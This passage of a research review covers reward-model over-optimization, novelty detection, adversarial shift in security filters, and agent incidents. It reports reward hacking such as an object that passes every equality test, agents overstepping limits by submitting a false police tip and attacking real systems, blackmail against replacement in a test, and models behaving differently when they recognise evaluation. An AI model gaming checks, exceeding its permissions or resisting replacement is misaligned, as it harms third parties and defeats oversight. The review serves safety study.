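Here α sets the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score, which represents the true quality of the answers, peaks at a d of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Beyond that point the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

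Regressional Goodhart, the form caused by noise, can't explain the fall if the noise follows a bell curve. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout those data, the reward model would learn to prefer length. The policy would then learn to write answers longer than any in those data, even though the extra length no longer helps. It would unintentionally become a source of novel inputs for the reward model.

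Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A larger policy did not over-optimize more than a smaller one, though the experiment included only two sizes. Methods that leave out the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same curve fits them.

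Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data allows a policy to go. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality is at most

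σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best. Collecting more data makes optimization safer, but slowly. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the useful K from about 5.3 to 9.9 and the limit on the gain by 37%. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters fit this general pattern closely.

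### Whether reward models disagree about novel answers

A natural way to detect the drift is to train several reward models and check whether they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. An invented example shows how these work:

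| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 4, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the first, while the two cautious rules avoid this mistake. None of the rules helps with the third answer.

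In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimization under either cautious rule. When they made a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among people, ensembles improved final quality by about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

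Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models with different random seeds for pretraining, fine-tuning or both. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. For example, the largest summarization models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Disagreement then grew during reinforcement learning, and the reward models led to quite different policies despite their similar accuracy on ordinary data.

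Ensembles still helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n summarization, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the original policy's answers 85.3% of the time. Answers chosen by an ensemble won 87.3% of the time when its members shared pretraining and 90% when they did not.

But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of over-optimization that the ensembles did not prevent. For instance, about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, which avoided numerical errors. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to detect.

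The members of an ensemble tend to disagree about inputs near the boundary between good and bad, but they can agree about inputs far from their training data because they all extrapolate in the same way. This is a serious weakness in a novelty signal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the result, in which the members' independent errors cancel out as the ensemble grows, but the policy converges to whatever their shared bias favors.

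### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem. An offline learner has only recorded data, such as driving logs, and can't try out an action to see what happens. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that the learner's policy may choose actions that the data barely cover, even when the environment hasn't changed.

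A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value is likely to pick an untested action whose value it has overestimated. Suppose ten untested actions all have a true value of 0, and the errors in their estimated values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, so the learner will often prefer that action to a well-tested one worth 1. The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimate where there is little data. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic in this sense, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) connects this idea to reward models.

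Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied pessimism with a more direct measure of novelty than disagreement. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. Its predictions are poor for atypical answers, so the size of its error serves as a novelty score, which they subtracted from the reward. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and also tested it on harder math (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the share of correct answers:

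| Questions | Reward only, best n | Reward only, n = 512 | Reward minus novelty, n = 512 | Least novel answer, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

This is encouraging for novelty detection because the score helped under selection pressure and kept helping when the questions were unfamiliar. The score also depended on good features. When Yu and colleagues used features from a randomly initialized network, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples never rose above 74.9%.

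However, choosing the least novel answer and ignoring the reward worked about as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. Much of the benefit may therefore come from relying less on a poor reward model. In one example, the penalized answer was wrong and broke the required format, so the score may partly have measured formatting. Selecting from 512 samples also applies fairly mild pressure, because every candidate is something the original model would write anyway.

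Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy can learn to produce answers that keep the novelty score low. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained policies with a penalty based on the Mahalanobis distance, which the image detector that Fort attacked also used. They measured how far each answer was from those the model gave before reinforcement learning. Across four language models, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward were clear outliers.

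With one of these models, Llama2-7B, the penalty improved results on prompts about harmlessness. The policy trained with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against a policy trained without it, lost 16.3%, and tied the rest. On helpfulness the difference was small, with 28.2% wins and 24.2% losses. GPT-4 judged these comparisons too, so exploits that fool GPT-4 would not show up in either result.

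The distance worked because Miao and colleagues had trained the reward model to discard information that didn't help predict people's preferences. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reported that outliers were not a reliable sign of over-optimization in a standard reward model. So a distance that identifies drift in one set of features can fail in another, and a developer would need examples of over-optimization to find out whether it works for a given set.

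Different novelty signals can also conflict. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a policy, using a different level of strictness to keep each one close to its starting point during an initial phase, then optimized each version against three reward models. With stricter training, the policy's answers were closer to the reward models' training data, a sign of familiarity, but the reward models disagreed about them more, a sign of novelty.

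Sahoo and colleagues also report that stricter training led to more over-optimization. This is weak evidence, because three conditions would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Their measure of damage divides each score by its starting value, and it reached the negative millions in one run. The conflict between the two signals is more interesting, though it comes from the same three conditions.

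### Exploiting graders during training

For tasks such as programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. This program makes no statistical errors, but it may still accept answers its designers never thought of.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a model that did this after further training. When asked to compute an answer, it returned an object that counts as equal to anything, so the tests passed without a solution. Like MIRI's tiny screwdriver, this is an edge case that meets the formal criterion but is useless.

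The same work took the model from before that training and trained a detector on its internal states, using text labeled for exploitation. On responses from the updated model, the detector's score stayed low through most of the reasoning and rose as the model settled on the trick. Fourteen of the flagged responses counted as false positives, but a language model that reviewed them found reasoning about exploits in ten. The result is promising, but the detector learned from examples of exploitation, so it detects a known kind of failure rather than novelty.

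Examples are now plentiful. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites the Terminal Wrench dataset, which contains 331 exploitable environments and 3,632 recorded exploits. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets into one benchmark and holds out entire sources for testing. Lee and Kang's results on image detectors support this choice, since detectors can otherwise learn to recognize the dataset.

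Reward hacking can also spread beyond the task that rewarded it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a policy to game rewards for code and found that it also became more sycophantic, although nothing in its training rewarded flattery. A detector trained on exploits in one domain helped suppress them in others. Both results suggest that different exploits have something in common, which would make unfamiliar ones easier to detect.

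### Over-optimization compared with a directed attack

A policy that maximizes a reward model's score will find a mixture of real improvements and answers that the model mistakenly scores too highly, because both raise the score. An attacker looks only for the mistakes, so over-optimization should do less damage than an attack on the same reward model.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, provide the most direct evidence for this. They trained one policy on a reward model for three times as long as gave the best results. They trained another to search for answers that the same reward model scored highly and a second one scored poorly. On 128 test prompts, a separate gold model judged the outcome:

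| Source of answers | Reward model prefers the worse of two answers | Reward model gives a very bad answer an above-average score |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimized policy | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Directed search | 100% | 100% |

Most of the over-optimized policy's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The directed search had an advantage because it made four attempts per prompt and kept the most promising one. But the gap was also large for three leading public reward models, where human judges found that the over-optimized policies succeeded 18% to 24% of the time and the directed search 79% to 100%. The search used only the reward models' scores, so an attacker with full access to their weights should do at least as well.

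This gap can narrow as a policy uses up the real improvements that its reward model can detect. Exploiting the reward model's mistakes then becomes the main way to raise the score further, so the policy's search becomes more like an attacker's. The falling part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured is consistent with this.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between two reward models is a sign of a bad answer. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among answers from the directed search, so answers with more disagreement tended to be worse. A developer who tested this signal only on ordinary answers would have discarded it. However, the −0.70 is partly a result of the search method, which was designed to find answers on which the two reward models disagreed. The signal would look much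 worse if the search instead targeted bad answers that both models rate highly.

They then added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the reward model's training data, labeled as bad, and repeated the process. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, a large gain in robustness to optimization. But the score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

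None of these experiments tests the same novelty detector under all three of natural shift, self-induced shift and white-box attack. Bukharin and colleagues come closest, but their target was a reward model, and their ordinary answers came from familiar prompts. Yu and colleagues tested a novelty score on unfamiliar questions and under selection, but did not attack it. Fort attacked a detector, but no policy had been trained to satisfy it. The ordering from natural shift to over-optimization to deliberate attack is plausible, but it comes from comparing different systems, and the size of each step for any one detector is unknown.

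## Records from systems in use

Security systems face natural and adversarial shift at the same time. The mail reaching a spam filter changes both because people write about new subjects and because spammers learn what the filter blocks. Most security systems with a long record are classifiers trained on known threats, so they are not quite novelty detectors, but real opponents have been working against them for decades.

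### Spam filters

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tested the same filter under both kinds of shift. The filter used naive Bayes, which multiplies together the evidence from each word in a message. In one setting, blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as letting a spam message through, and the filter blocked a message only when the odds of spam exceeded 5.5 to 1. For example, if the odds for a message are 1,000 to 1 and its sender adds eight words that are common in legitimate mail, each of which halves the odds, the odds fall to about 4 to 1 and the message gets through.

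The test mail contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. With no changes to the mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues imitated natural shift by training the filter on one collection of mail and testing it on another. It did only slightly worse than a filter trained on the second collection, but it became useless against a spammer who could add up to 20 words to a message. The test of natural shift used only one pair of collections, and the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked, but few experiments test a single system against both natural and adversarial shift.

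Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that checks whether a harmless-looking message could be disguised spam. It missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms, but it had the unrealistic advantage of knowing exactly what each change would cost the spammer. In a simulation of repeated rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer's favorite innocent words began to look suspicious, so the spammer stopped using them, after which they looked innocent again.

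Dalvi and colleagues argued that learners designed to track gradual changes in their data don't solve the problem, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

Records from systems in use are much vaguer than these laboratory figures. Naive Bayes filters worked well at first, until spammers started inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues describe this decline but don't measure it. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett complained that researchers generally treated spam as a static classification problem, and noted that realistic collections of mail were hard to acquire and share.

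### Intrusion detectors that nobody installed

Sommer and Paxson (2010) found a "striking gap" between the large amount of research on machine learning for intrusion detection and its rare use in practice. Novelty detection seems well suited to computer networks, since a new kind of attack should look unlike normal traffic. They argued, however, that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning does well, partly because errors have very serious consequences and normal traffic is extremely varied.

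A detector can score well in the laboratory and still be useless to an operator. Suppose a network handles a million connections a day, ten of which are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal connections has an AUROC of about 99%, but it also produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, or about a thousand for every real attack.

This can happen without an attacker trying to evade the detector. The gap that Sommer and Paxson described is therefore weak evidence about adversarial shift, because operators rarely install these detectors and there is little record of how attackers would have adapted to them. It is better evidence that natural shift is harder to handle in the field than in the laboratory. Lecture slides from Stanford that cite their work recommend narrowing a system's scope and preferring classification to outlier detection, in effect advising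 many operators to stop looking for novelty in general.

### Malware classifiers that age

Published classifiers for Android malware had F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score combines the share of malware that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two mistakes in experimental design commonly inflated such results. They evaluated three classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

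One mistake is to test on an unrealistic mixture of malware and harmless apps. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps:

| Share of malware in the test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.48 |

Splitting apps at random into training and test sets is a mistake because a malware classifier can then learn from next year's malware before researchers test it on this year's, which is impossible in real use. Pendlebury and colleagues required every training app to be older than every test app. An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time even when developers retrain them.

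A malware classifier gets worse over time partly because of ordinary changes, such as new phone features and new kinds of app, and partly because malware authors rewrite their code once security software starts to recognize it. A dated collection of apps can show the total decline but doesn't record why the apps changed, so the decline is only an upper limit on the effect of evasion.

### What real evasion looks like

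Images can show more about motive, because some alterations make sense only as attempts to get past a filter. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected 4,042,698 images from two Chinese social media sites, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. They built a tool to find pornographic advertisements that spammers had disguised, and it flagged 4,353 images.

The disguises were obvious. Almost half the images had visible noise, about a third had something covering part of the picture, a quarter were rotated and a fifth were blurred. Four widely used content detectors, including Google's and Yahoo's, each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures somewhat understate the detectors' performance, because Yuan and colleagues counted only images that had evaded at least one of them.

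Yuan and colleagues also looked for imperceptible changes, the focus of most research on adversarial examples, and found none. To check that their tool could detect such images, they made 200 of their own, and it detected 196. The spammers seem to have relied on a fixed set of simple tricks. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of 1,325 images were variants of one picture.

This supports the objection by Gilmer and colleagues that few real attackers need their changes to be invisible, but the evidence comes from two websites in 2018, where crude methods were enough. Spammers might turn to subtler methods if detectors learned to handle noise and rotation.

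The spammers' images are heavily distorted, but people can still understand them. In slides about the work, Yuan and colleagues contrast them with standard adversarial examples, which have little noise, and with corrupted images, which have a lot of noise and no meaning. A benchmark for this kind of attacker should therefore allow large changes to the pixels as long as a person can still recognize the content.

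A benchmark should report the worst result as well as the average. Yuan and colleagues applied several distortions to 250 ordinary explicit images. Rotating an image by 45 degrees made it harder to detect, while rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees had little effect. Suppose a detector catches 80% of images rotated by 90 degrees and 30% of those rotated by 45 degrees. It would score 55% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but it would catch only 30% of the images from a spammer who has noticed the difference and always rotates by 45 degrees.

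The same evidence is somewhat encouraging for natural benchmarks. Noise, blur and odd angles also occur in ordinary photographs, so a detector that handles them well already blocks some of the methods spammers favor. Progress on natural shift probably helps more against an opponent with a few stock tricks than against one who can compute gradients.

### Agents in situations of their own making

An AI agent can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own actions, without any opponent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's family of models, took unintended actions on real websites, including running commands on outside servers, submitting a sensitive form and accessing restricted data. Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had minimal impact. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic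 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company classed most of the behaviors as "persistence", in which Claude meets an obstacle and "works around a restriction instead of stopping."

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the false tip came from a model that was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page, which nobody had picked to cause an error, was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips to the police. The model made up a vague sighting and submitted it without asking. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. They left this case open, much as MIRI's tank pictures left open how to label an American tank in sunshine.

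In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents. All four occurred during cybersecurity exercises, in which models try to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they attacked real systems.

The models had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real, and their responses varied. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. An internal research model first concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, then realized its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

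Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its incident, without the history that led up to them. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system, so the model was better at noticing that something was wrong when it wasn't in the middle of a task. A benchmark that shows a detector one input at a time would measure its ability outside a task, where this model did better.

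Anthropic tested whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's mistaken account of its surroundings as true. The model produced that account through its own errors, without any adversary involved.

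### How often this happens

The clearest rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate in those conditions could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

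For the September assessment, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

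Finding all four known incidents is a useful but weak check on the scan, because a scan that missed 40% of such incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than any that remain. The 481 million transcripts aren't the right denominator for a failure rate, because in most of them the model was probably never in a comparable position. A meaningful rate would require counting the times a model reached an unexpected situation and stopped, which attract much less attention.

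### Models that recognize tests

Developers need field records partly because models can behave differently in tests than in use, and language models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 83%, compared with 92% for a human baseline. Both models and people recognized tests more easily when the transcripts showed agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for the same ability.

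There is some evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. The Jerusalem Post describes experiments from 2025 in which Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company that was about to replace it, and the model often resorted to blackmail. In one version, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it had stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it had stated that it was in a test. This comparison groups runs by what the model wrote, so other differences between the runs might explain part of the gap.

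A small calculation shows the effect on a test score. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it takes a situation for a test and 10% of the time when it takes it for real. Suppose also that it recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests. Its failure rate is then

- in testing: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%
- in use: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

If the model gets better at recognizing tests and identifies 95% of them, its measured failure rate falls to about 1.5%, but its failure rate in use stays at 9.1%. The test would appear to show progress even though the model was no safer.

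Natural-shift benchmarks do not sample the difference between testing and use. Researchers can add new hospitals, cameras and weather, but every item is still part of a test. If a model responds to signs of being tested, nearly every benchmark item will contain those signs, just as the American tanks in MIRI's parable were all under cloud. Passing the benchmark may then be almost no evidence that the model is safe, as in Yudkowsky's example of the con man.

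Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In the cybersecurity incidents, models used the belief that everything was simulated as a reason to go ahead with an attack. When Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models did harmful things less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet. According to Anthropic, building tests that give a representative picture of behavior in use is an open research problem.

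### Missed cases and missing comparisons

Field records avoid the problem of artificial tests, but someone has to find the failures and decide to publish them. Anthropic did not discover the false police tip until 72 days after the model sent it. Bot Mutiny also cites a report that Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' websites in May 2026, and that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. If so, the case would be some evidence that agents can stop, and it almost went unpublished.

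A long record with few known failures can therefore be misleading. An Anthropic risk report links Claude Opus 4.6's continuity with earlier models to lower risks from distribution shift between testing and deployment. It is reasonable to trust a model more when similar ones have done well, but an early version of Opus 4.6 caused the fourth cybersecurity incident in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

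Field records also usually lack a control group, so nobody can say how much of a malware classifier's decline is due to evasion. A mail provider could estimate this for spam by training two filters on different features of the same mail, installing one and keeping the other secret. Natural drift should affect both, while spammers can adapt only to the installed one. If the installed filter's catch rate fell from 80% to 50% and the secret one's from 80% to 70%, evasion would probably account for at least 20 of the 30 points lost. The share could be larger because some tricks developed against the installed filter also work on the secret one.

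For agents, the nearest equivalent is to rerun a model from a point in its own record with one piece of evidence changed, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 incident. Stronger hints that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
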